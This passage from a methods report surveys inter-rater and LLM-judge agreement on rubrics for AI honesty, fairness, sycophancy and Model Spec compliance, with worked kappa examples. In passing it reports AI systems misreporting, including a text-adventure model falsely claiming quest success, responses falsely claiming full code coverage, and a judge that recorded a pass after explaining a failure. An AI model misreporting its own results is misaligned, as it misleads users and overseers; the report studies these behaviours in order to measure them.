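A company's published rules should be a good test of whether raters can apply one stated standard, because they already exist and were carefully worded. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited models against the rules that AI companies had published for them, using models as judges. To check those judges, they hired three people who specialise in labelling data for AI, at about $14 an hour. The raters marked each of 60 responses from three models as compliant or not with a particular statement from OpenAI's Model Spec.

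The three pairs of human raters had kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, so two of the pairs agreed about as often as chance would predict. Agreement between a person and a model judge ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. On average, each person agreed with the model judges at least as well as with the other two people, but the people agreed so little with each other that this was a very easy standard to meet.

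Ahmed and colleagues blame the low figures on most responses being compliant, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In the main audit, the model judges rated about a fifth of GPT-4.1's responses as breaking OpenAI's rules. If violations were that common among the 60 responses, raters who were right 90% of the time would have had a kappa of about 0.53.

The sample is also very small. If two raters each flag three responses out of 60, their kappa is −0.05 when they have no flagged responses in common, 0.30 when they have one and 0.65 when they have two. A couple of labels could therefore change the result from no agreement to respectable agreement. The study gives no reason to think that people can apply the Model Spec consistently, though it doesn't prove that they can't.

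The model judges sometimes agreed because they all applied a rule too literally. In one test, a user asked for detailed CPR instructions because a friend was lying unconscious beside a pool and the ambulance had not arrived. Three models gave the instructions, and all three judges marked all three responses as violations of the rule on imminent harm, which requires the assistant to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Ahmed and colleagues think the responses served the rule's purpose of preventing harm.

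In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample and harder cases. They generated requests that force a model to make a tradeoff between two values, such as doing a task as asked and giving sound business advice. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against the full text of the Model Spec, labelling each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

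Claude found a problem with 48% of the responses, o3 with 36% and Gemini with 37%. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The judges objected to 40% of the responses on average, so rare violations can't explain the kappa. At that rate, they would agree only about 52% of the time by chance (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), and they agreed 72% of the time on average.

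After reading examples, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. One such disagreement closely resembles the laptop reply. A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The model supplied a detailed outline of other scientific subjects. The o3 judge passed the response because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude failed it because the Model Spec calls for factual accuracy, and the response deliberately left out two well-established theories.

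This case differs from the laptop case because the parent had asked for the omission and so was not misled by it. The children might be misled, but they were not talking to the model. A rubric for misleading omissions would have to specify whose beliefs count, and the two judges' disagreement suggests that the Model Spec did not make this clear enough.

In another case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan risk, and the model gave a simplified example after explaining that it had no access to any bank's real method. Claude was more lenient this time and accepted the example as educational, while o3 objected that the response lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Claude flagged more responses overall, but each judge was sometimes the stricter one, so adjusting Claude's pass mark would not have removed the disagreements.

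### Agreement about political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) provides one of the few published sets of agreement figures for a fairness rubric. Its paired-prompt test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, mostly American. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether one response in each pair is better or both are similarly helpful, and only similarly helpful pairs count as even-handed.

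Anthropic checked the grader by giving the same rubric to two other models and comparing their verdicts on a sample of 250 prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the grader 94% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time. In what Anthropic calls a similar evaluation, human raters had agreed with each other 85% of the time. The company concluded that models were substantially more consistent than human raters.

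Anthropic's documentation for the test, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, also reports kappas of 0.76 for Opus 4.1 and 0.55 for GPT-5. A difference of two percentage points in raw agreement thus corresponds to a difference of 0.21 in kappa. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 75% for the comparison with Opus 4.1 and 82% for GPT-5. Chance agreement was this high because the graders called most pairs even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that the labels were unbalanced and suggests comparing agreement between models with agreement between people instead.

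But people did a similar but not identical task, and Anthropic doesn't give a kappa for them. Agreement of 85% would mean a kappa of 0.70 if the labels were evenly split, but only 0.40 if chance agreement was 75%. Models plausibly apply this rubric more consistently than people do, but the comparison is too loose to establish by how much. Models may also agree because they learned from similar text and miss the same things.

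An appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* examines where the GPT-5 and Claude graders differed. They differed most on responses from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying that the issue is complex and people have different views. It also accepted some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one was better argued. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders used the same rubric but seem to have weighted its parts differently, so they could agree 92% of the time and still differ about what fairness requires.

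### Agreement about sycophancy and manufactured intimacy

Raters have had mixed success in agreeing on sycophancy. An early version of *The Granularity Gap* reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three raters and took this as a sign that the trait was well defined, but the study later withdrew the figure. The study's two main raters had a kappa of 0.54 on the 50 responses they both labelled, and the kappa for all five raters was 0.31.

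The LLM judge in that study agreed with the human consensus (kappa of 0.78) more than the humans agreed with each other, partly because a consensus is easier to match than an individual, as Hitzig and colleagues found with their rubrics. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97% of the time. A fair comparison would also test how well each person matches the consensus of the others.

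In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement when they tested chatbots for behaviour that might make people too attached to them. Under their criteria, a chatbot should not claim to have a body or a home, flatter the user, go along with false beliefs or let somebody go on thinking it is human. Six people labelled 180 responses, two people to each response, using the same written criteria as the LLM judges. The pairs agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.65 with the human raters, compared with 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4.

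These numbers are high for judgements about social behaviour. The design probably helped, because each rater only had to decide whether a response violated a single criterion. The researchers had also chosen requests likely to provoke violations, so violations were not rare.

Davide and Collovà (2026) report in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* how agreement changed with the number of labels. They studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that often accepts a false assumption hidden in a question, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They altered the model's internal processing to weaken the false assumption. Two raters then judged whether 25 new answers had corrected it, without knowing which came from the altered model and which from a control.

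The two raters agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was corrected, with a kappa of 0.68. With five labels, including "partial", "unchanged" and "degraded", they agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. (The paper gives 0.45 in one place, but 0.54 everywhere else.) Davide and Collovà blame the rubric for the lower agreement and base their conclusions only on the corrected-or-not distinction.

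They had first used a language model as one of the two raters. The model agreed with the human rater more than a second person later did on the yes/no question (0.76), but less on the five labels (0.42), because it never used two of them. A tester who collected only yes/no answers would have thought the model was the better choice of second rater.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

| Source | What raters judged | Who was compared | Percent agreement | Kappa |
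|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Compliance with OpenAI's rules, 60 responses | Pairs of people | – | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | The same responses | A person and a model | – | −0.09 to 0.34 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with OpenAI's rules, 5,000 responses | Three models | 68–77% | 0.42 (Fleiss) |
| Anthropic | Political even-handedness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 |
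| Anthropic | Political even-handedness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 |
| Anthropic | A similar task | People | 85% | – |
| *The Granularity Gap* | Sycophancy | Five people | – | 0.31 (Fleiss) |
| Huang and colleagues | Nine social behaviours, 180 responses | Pairs of people | 87% | 0.73 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Helpful and harmful behaviours | A model and an expert majority | 83% | 0.67 |
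| Davide and Collovà | Correction of a falsehood, yes or no | Two people | 84% | 0.68 |
| Davide and Collovà | The same answers, five labels | Two people | 68% | 0.54 |

Ranking these studies by kappa would be a mistake. GPT-5 and the Claude grader agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55, while the ImpactBench judge and the expert majority agreed 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. The second pair has the higher kappa because its labels must have been split about evenly, which put chance agreement near 50%, so neither pair is clearly more reliable.

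The usual cut-offs don't help much either, because they don't account for how common the violations are or what the scores are for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. *DepreSym* sets a minimum alpha of 0.667, and Davide and Collovà mention a convention of 0.70 for five-level scales.

Pooling several criteria can inflate kappa. Suppose two raters judge 100 replies on two criteria. They both pass 90 replies on the first criterion and both fail 90 on the second. On each criterion they disagree about the other 10, with each rater passing 5 that the other fails. Kappa is −0.05 for each criterion, because the raters never agree on which replies are exceptions. If the tester pools all 200 pairs of labels, passes and fails are equally common, and kappa rises to 0.80. This higher value reflects only the raters' agreement that most replies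 pass the first criterion and fail the second.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports a milder discrepancy between its overall kappa, 0.54, and the values for separate criteria, which are 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clarity and staying within scope. The paper warns that the overall kappa is higher than the average across the criteria and recommends looking at each criterion separately.

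Agreement figures also depend on how unsure answers are counted. In *AcuityBench*, one rater marked 1 of 132 responses as unclear and the other marked 15. Agreement was 73% with all of these responses excluded and 64% with them counted as disagreements. In ImpactBench, ten of the project's own experts reviewed 87 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 70, disagreed with 6 and were unsure about 11, so agreement was 80% with the unsure answers included and 92% without them.

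Researchers also sometimes exclude a rater. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) asked six people to compare 120 pairs of answers and left out one who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. The alpha for the remaining five was 0.47. Excluding a careless rater may be reasonable, but excluding someone for low agreement is almost certain to raise the measured agreement, and that person might have held a minority view.

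The choice of human panel can matter more than any of this. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one set of LLM scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two human panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings had a high reliability of 0.83, so carelessness doesn't explain the low correlation. Their ratings varied with the article being summarized but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which was the difference the tester wanted to measure. The result is not evidence that experts are more skilful, because only the experts had gone through a round of resolving their disagreements. A claim such as "our judge agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

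### Where raters agree least

Comparisons between criteria are safer within a single study. Huang and colleagues had people label 20 responses for each of their nine criteria and compared those labels with the LLM judges' verdicts.

| Behaviour | Kappa between people | Kappa between Claude Opus 4.6 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Saying "we" as if human | 0.90 | 0.75 |
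| Prolonging the conversation unnecessarily | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Claiming emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Offering itself in place of human relationships | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Not disclosing that it is an AI | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Deferring to the user's mistaken claims | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Imitating human speech to seem human | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With only 20 responses per criterion, one changed label moves the percent agreement between people by five points, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The larger differences make sense. Raters can point to the words in which a chatbot says it grew up by the sea, but they have to guess whether casual speech is there to make the chatbot seem human or just to communicate clearly, because the text seldom makes that clear.

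Two of the criteria resemble the main dispute about the laptop. Inventing personal information is a false statement, and people agreed on it in 19 of 20 cases. A chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI is an omission, and it counts as a violation only when the user seems to be treating the chatbot as a real person. People agreed on that in 16 of 20 cases. All three LLM judges also matched people better on the false statements than on the omissions, by a wide margin for GPT-5.4 (0.85 against 0.29) and a narrow one for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.75 against 0.68).

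Omissions aren't always hard to judge. In the drug discovery study, people agreed most on completeness. Perhaps it is easier to tell what a full answer to a technical question should contain than what a user in a casual chat has failed to realise.

People and models don't always struggle with the same criteria. People agreed on flattery 90% of the time, but none of the three LLM judges matched them more than 70% of the time. On unnecessary attempts to prolong the conversation, people had a kappa of 0.90 with each other, while GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.18 with them. High agreement between people therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can replace them, and a tester has to check each criterion before using an LLM judge for it.

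Raters also tend to disagree about middle categories. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between a rater who called a comparison a tie and one who picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Davide and Collovà's raters had similar trouble telling a partial correction from no correction. Raters of the shop's assistant will probably agree about a reply that denies the overheating and one that warns of it plainly, but disagree about one that says the laptop "can get warm".

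## Whether a rubric makes raters agree more

Most of the agreement figures so far come from raters who all had the same instructions, so they can't show how much the instructions helped. To find that out, a researcher has to vary the rubric while raters score the same responses.

### People with and without guidelines

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and got a link to detailed guidelines. A control group made the same judgment with only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

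| What the raters got | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines made a very large difference, and the high kappa means that raters weren't simply calling nearly every post harmless.

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave personal opinions, and the same posts tended to cause disagreement within both groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own views. A one-line rule such as "an honest reply does not mislead the customer" would probably do no better, because raters would still have to decide what misleads.

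The guidelines may not explain all of the improvement in agreement. The researchers also asked the guideline group, but not the control group, to judge objectively and set their feelings aside. They used only posts on which three earlier raters had split 2 to 1, which also favoured a large effect. People can agree very well on clearly hateful or clearly harmless posts with minimal guidelines, so a rubric has less room to improve agreement on them.

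The result also may not carry over to honesty. A rater can usually tell from a 140-character post whether it is abusive and whom it attacks. To judge the laptop reply, a rater needs facts that aren't in the reply and has to guess what the customer will believe. Guidelines can supply the facts, but they can't list every belief a customer might form. Long, carefully drafted guidelines don't guarantee agreement either. When three people applied OpenAI's Model Spec, two of the three pairs agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

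### Less noise, a narrower question or a changed verdict

Raters can come to agree more for several reasons, and some of them do nothing for the quality of the score.

Suppose two raters both think that an honest assistant must mention relevant faults, but each misjudges a random 10% of replies because they can't remember every product's faults. They agree on 82% of replies. If a fact sheet reduces this noise by halving their mistakes, they agree on just over 90%, and their verdicts also fit their own standard more often.

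A rubric could instead narrow the question by counting only false statements, which would give the laptop reply full marks. The two raters might then agree on 98% of replies, but they would no longer be judging omissions.

A rubric's wording can also change raters' verdicts even when the question seems the same. Raters who would say a reply is not misleading might still say yes if the rubric asked whether it could mislead any customer. They would then fail more replies, and their agreement could go up or down.

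An agreement figure can't separate these effects, so a tester needs other evidence. If the rubric reduced noise, each rater should give the same verdict more often when shown the same reply twice. If it changed the verdict, a different share of replies will pass. To find out whether it narrowed the question, the tester has to compare the scores with an outside standard of honesty.

The guidelines in the hate speech experiment told raters which of several reasonable views to apply, as Röttger and colleagues intended, so they probably narrowed the question more than they reduced random error in the ratings. The paper doesn't report how many posts got a different majority label as a result, so the number could be large or very small.

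### Asking for facts or for a verdict

Verdicts can change a lot even when the rule stays the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

Some people ticked which of three listed features were present, without learning that there was a rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three. Other people read the rule, said whether the picture or comment broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item by each method.

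The researchers found more violations when they worked them out from the features than when people judged them directly. The two methods should give the same result, since the rule depends only on the features. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. Roughly speaking, people were more willing to call a dog large than to say that it broke a rule against large dogs.

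Part of the difference could come from counting an item as a violation if it gets even one tick. If someone wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time, a harmless item has about a 14% chance of getting at least one. But for 11 of the 12 features, people also ticked the feature less often when they were applying the rule. This comparison is imperfect, because they ticked the features after giving a verdict, and someone who has just said that a meal is allowed has little reason to tick "high sugar content".

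A lack of context doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers told another group what each judgement was for, such as deciding whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", and their answers still differed from those of people who applied the rule. The choice of method mattered more for disputed meals. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of those on which at least a fifth of the feature raters disagreed.

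The four-question rubric for the laptop reply works like the feature lists, since raters answer the questions and the tester works out the verdict. On this evidence, it might fail replies that the same raters would pass if the tester just asked them whether the assistant had broken the shop's honesty rule.

It is unclear which verdict would be right. People may be too reluctant to accuse, or they may notice excuses that the listed features leave out, as McDowell would expect. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is holistic and does not divide neatly into facts and a rule. They also trained models on each kind of label, and in all four settings the models trained on the feature answers found more violations than people did. A tester who wants an LLM judge to give verdicts should therefore collect human verdicts to train or check it, even though questions about facts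 look more objective.

### Editing a rubric for an LLM judge

A researcher can easily give an LLM judge many versions of a rubric and compare the scores. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which scored school essays and judged how well AI responses followed instructions. The human scores came from existing datasets, so the human raters had used only the original rubrics. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a model and the human raters put every pair of items in the same order, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

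The biggest improvement came from asking about one criterion at a time. In the instruction-following task, each response had its own list of yes/no questions. GPT-4o's tau with the human experts was 0.167 when it answered the whole list in one request and 0.464 when each question had a separate request. Llama improved almost as much, from 0.166 to 0.445. When the models answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes", a pattern that resembles the halo effect in human raters.

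Adding background and three sample essays (one strong, one average and one weak) helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion, compared with scoring all the criteria together. The gains varied widely. Tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554 on word choice, but only from 0.696 to 0.698 on the content of answers to another essay question. The same additions made Llama slightly worse on three criteria than separate requests alone, so testers can't assume that examples will help every judge.

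Splitting one judgement into several did not reliably help either. In the instruction-following task, GPT-4o's ratings agreed better with people's when it gave an overall score (0.536) than when it answered separate questions (0.464). Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting the "yes" answers gives every question the same weight, which people don't do when they judge a response as a whole. An honesty score that counts passed criteria has the same weakness, since leaving out a fire warning would lower the score as much as leaving out a note about colour.

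Huynh and colleagues also compared each model's overall essay scores with its scores on separate criteria. The two rubrics differed somewhat. For example, one included spelling and similar conventions, while the other told raters to ignore them. GPT-4o's two sets of scores still matched closely, with a tau of up to 0.88, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for people. Huynh and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a consistent understanding of essay quality. Another possible explanation is that its scores depend too little on the rubric. The comparison with people is also uneven, because different people used the two rubrics.

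### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If almost any added example can raise agreement, a rise after an edit doesn't show that the editor fixed the right part of the rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of fixing the right part from the effect of adding any example.

The researchers first had a language model split existing rubrics into short clauses. Five LLM judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then applied each clause to a set of practice items, and the researchers identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote those clauses using the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. If the judges had agreed unanimously on some items, the researchers could attach those as examples.

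For comparison, the editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from the rest, under the same instructions. For example, if an honesty rubric has ten clauses and the judges mostly argue about "relevant omission" and "undue confidence", one new version rewrites those two clauses and the control version rewrites two of the other eight. If agreement rises more with the first version than with the control, the choice of clauses mattered, but if it rises equally with both, rewriting other clauses works just as well.

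The judges then scored new items with each version. The items were news summaries, medical conversations and chat responses that drew on supplied facts, and people had already rated them all.

| | News summaries | Medical conversations | Chat responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha between judges** | | | |
| Original rubric | 0.577 | 0.375 | 0.659 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.362 | 0.685 |
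| Random clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.359 | 0.678 |
| **Agreement with people** | | | |
| Original rubric | 0.501 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.494 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| Random clauses rewritten | 0.516 | 0.665 | 0.748 |

The measure of agreement with people differs between the three datasets, so those figures are comparable only within a column.

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses met this standard. Alpha rose by 0.069 compared with the original rubric (interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 compared with the random edits, so the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with the human experts changed by only −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so it is unclear whether that agreement rose or fell.

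On the other two datasets, neither agreement between judges nor agreement with people met the standards the researchers had set. This is only weak evidence that rewriting doesn't work there. In the medical rubric, for example, the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the scored items.

Less noise can explain only part of the rise on the news summaries. Each judge scored some of the items three times, and three of the five judges repeated their own scores more often with the rewritten clauses. The other two became less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a different score in 11% of repeat comparisons, up from 9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 9%, up from 6%. Han and Kim suggest that the editor chose one reading of each unclear clause and the judges all adopted it, whether or not the experts had read it that way.

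The shop's assistant must mention any "known" fault, and judges may disagree about whether that includes faults recorded in files the assistant can't read. An editor could settle the dispute by changing "known" to "recorded anywhere in the shop's files". The judges would then agree more, but customers might think it harsh to call the assistant dishonest for not mentioning a fault it couldn't see. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then using a few human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

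Agreement with people was higher with the random edits than with the targeted ones in all three datasets, but every confidence interval included zero, so this is at most weak evidence. Three of the judges also belong to the same model family as the editor and may have interpreted its wording more easily than other models would.

While testing the judges, the researchers found a simpler fault in one medical criterion. It required a response not to ask follow-up questions, but two judges passed a response that contained only follow-up questions. One of them correctly explained that the response failed, then recorded that it had met the criterion. A judge could easily make the same mistake with the rubric for the laptop reply, because "yes" is a good answer to whether every statement is true but a bad answer to whether the reply leaves something out. Rewording the second question as "Does the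 reply mention every known drawback?" would make "yes" a good answer to both.

### Deleting the criteria that judges dispute

A tester can also delete a disputed criterion instead of rewriting it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a measurability score based on how often all the judges agree when they apply it. If the judges are unanimous on *a* of *n* responses, the score is

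measurability = (1 + *a*) / (2 + *n*).

The extra 1 and 2 keep the score away from the extremes when there are few responses. Under the strictest setting they tested, a criterion stays in the rubric if it scores at least 0.80. A criterion with unanimity on 17 of 20 responses would stay, because it scores 18/22, or 0.82. With unanimity on only 15 of 20, it would score 0.73 and be dropped.

On a set of rubrics for legal work, filtering raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The researchers got this increase by no longer counting some of the verdicts the judges had already given, much as an exam gets easier when the examiner removes the most troublesome questions. No judge became better at applying a criterion, so the closer agreement with people doesn't show that filtering works better than rewriting.

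The measurability score also predicted poorly which criteria the judges and people would agree about. Its correlation with human agreement on the legal rubrics was only 0.127. The correlation was nearly 0.6 on financial reports, but the reference labels there came from language models. On the legal work, the judges gave a positive label 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and filtering did not fully remove the mismatch.

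Deleting criteria can greatly narrow what a rubric measures. For one group of financial tasks, only 286 of 624 criteria remained. In the laptop rubric, the criterion most likely to be deleted is whether the omission mattered to this customer. Without it, raters would have to fail an assistant for not mentioning the overheating to someone who only wants to read email. They would agree more about such replies, but their scores would be worse.

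### Human-written and model-written criteria

Who writes the criteria can matter more than who applies them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two experienced annotators to choose the better of two AI responses to each of 100 requests. The annotators used human-written criteria for one set of judgements and criteria written by Google's Gemini for the other. A choice counted as correct if it matched the human preference already recorded for that pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

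The annotators were right 92% of the time with the human-written criteria and 61% of the time with Gemini's. As a judge, Gemini scored 83% with the human-written criteria and 54% with its own. The annotators therefore did much worse with Gemini's criteria than Gemini did with the human-written ones.

In one of the two examples that concern honesty, a user asked for code that would convert every possible database query from one format to another. The human-written rubric treated this as unrealistic and rewarded a response that admitted it and offered to handle a limited set of queries. The model-written rubric required particular programming tools and complete coverage, so it penalised the honest response and passed one that falsely claimed to handle every query.

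In the other example, the user asked how much savings of 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a calculation that assumed 3%. A company that trained its assistant on the model's rubric would teach it to invent missing facts.

The paper reports the two annotators' accuracy but not how often they agreed with each other. If their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on about 85% of pairs with the human rubrics and 52% with Gemini's. But mistakes caused by a bad criterion aren't independent. If a rubric rewards numerical answers, two careful annotators will both prefer the made-up calculation, so they will agree even though both are wrong.

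The annotators never judged the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how much the human-written criteria helped them, or whether Gemini's criteria made them worse than they would have been on their own. GPT-5.1 did judge without a rubric, and was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% using a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% using a human-written one. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult pairs, in many of which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, so model-written criteria would probably do less damage on ordinary pairs.

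### Rubrics, comparisons and instruction in education

Education researchers have studied the reliability of marking for decades. Summarising that work in *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that rubrics can produce high agreement because they limit what markers attend to and have to judge. They cite Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of scoring rubrics. A rubric therefore raises agreement partly by narrowing the question. This does little harm if the criteria cover what makes an essay good, but markers may recognise qualities that nobody managed to write down.

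Markers can also reach high agreement without a rubric if they compare two essays at a time and pick the better one. Earlier studies found that this was more reliable than rubric marking for complex work such as essays, and that novices could be about as reliable as experienced markers. With either method, though, markers may agree because they notice the same superficial features, such as length.

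Yang and colleagues tested the two methods on AI-written legal work. The legal rubrics that Chen and colleagues filtered come from this experiment. For each of 30 tasks, a model wrote responses at three levels of quality, following instructions about depth, precision and similar features. Then 51 lawyers used expert-written rubrics to score responses on some tasks and chose between pairs of responses on others.

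When the lawyers compared two responses, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores were higher for that response 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap was much larger when the lawyers' answers were combined. The average correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, while rubric scoring took 4.7.

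The rubrics seem not to have distinguished the levels well. Responses from different levels got the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. The rubrics may have missed important qualities, or measured something other than what the researchers varied.

Length complicates the result, because the better responses also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality responses to reverse which response in each pair was longer. From the lawyers' new choices, they estimated that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing it would leave a success rate of about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54%. But Yang and colleagues point out that longer legal work may be better, since covering unusual cases takes space.

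This uncertainty would matter even more for honesty. An assistant that adds irrelevant caveats may look more open than one that states the single important fault. A comparison also can't show whether either reply is good enough, because the rater must pick one even if both hide the overheating. A tester could use comparisons to look for qualities that the rubric misses, but would still need a standard for passing.

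Better instruction is another remedy, but how well it works seems to depend on what raters lack. Huynh and colleagues cite research in which concrete examples and more specific instructions made paid online workers more accurate when they did not already know the subject. A rater who doesn't know how video editing strains a laptop is in the same position. Instruction may help less when the problem is raters' attitudes. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which prompts designed to counter racial bias in hate speech labels reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

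### The nearest tests on honesty

A brief search found no experiment testing whether people given a rubric for an AI system's honesty or fairness agree with each other more than people given none. Such an experiment could copy the three groups in the hate speech study and add a fourth that gets the fact sheet but no rubric. If the fact sheet alone raised agreement, the raters had mostly lacked information. If only the full rubric raised agreement, the rubric had probably settled what they should count as dishonest.

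*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes a small before-and-after comparison on a related trait, how certain an AI response sounds. Two of its authors coded responses as hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"). At first their kappa was only 0.498. They reread the definitions and scored the responses again, as their plan allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0 on 359 responses.

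Perfect agreement on so many responses suggests that the raters had settled a difference over the rules rather than just become more careful. The difference may have come from the rule that a plain statement counts as "qualified", since many people would call such a statement assertive. A rater who had overlooked that rule would make the same mistake on hundreds of responses and could correct them all after rereading the rules once. But the cause is uncertain, because the study had no control group and no record of how the raters resolved their disagreements.

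Clearer rules did not make raters agree more in Bronder's *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026). He had a language model play a text adventure and declare at the end whether it had completed its quest, while the game software recorded whether it had. The model often falsely claimed success, and some of its closing messages obscured the failure by talking about meaning, such as "the quest was the walking". Bronder judged which messages did this or talked similarly about legacy or sacrifice. A professional game designer then judged 28 of the same cases using only the basic rules.

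They agreed on 19 of the 28 cases. In seven of the nine disputed cases, the designer had said yes and Bronder had said no. Bronder wrote out his finer distinctions in plain language and asked the designer to judge the nine cases again. Only two of the seven answers changed to no. One of the other two changed from no to yes. Bronder's distinctions could only exclude cases, so some of the changes were probably random. The designer spent 2.6 times as long on each case but came little closer to Bronder's answers.

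Bronder then compared five sets of ratings of the 28 cases, two from people and three from language models. Each rater answered yes in between 15 and 26 cases, and all five agreed on only nine. He concludes that the rules settled the clear cases, while each rater's own strictness decided the rest. The same may well be true of honesty, but this is weak evidence for it, because only one person received the clearer rules and the raters were looking for a style of writing rather than judging the model's honesty.

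## Calibrating an automated scorer against human raters

An LLM judge can be stricter or more lenient than people who use the same rubric. Calibrating a scorer means adjusting it, or correcting its results, so that they match reference ratings, which are the human ratings the tester treats as the standard. The work has six steps:

1. Sample responses from every model that the scorer will score, including enough suspected violations.
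2. Have several people rate each response.
3. Set some of the rated responses aside.
4. Use the rest to adjust the scorer.
5. Test the scorer on the responses set aside.
6. Correct the final result for the errors that remain.

### Sampling and rating the responses

A random sample often contains too few violations to estimate the scorer's success rate precisely. If 5% of the shop assistant's replies are dishonest, 200 random replies will include about 10 dishonest ones. If the scorer catches 8 of those 10, its true success rate could be from 44% to 97%. The tester can find more violations by adding replies the scorer has flagged, but then she has to weight the results.

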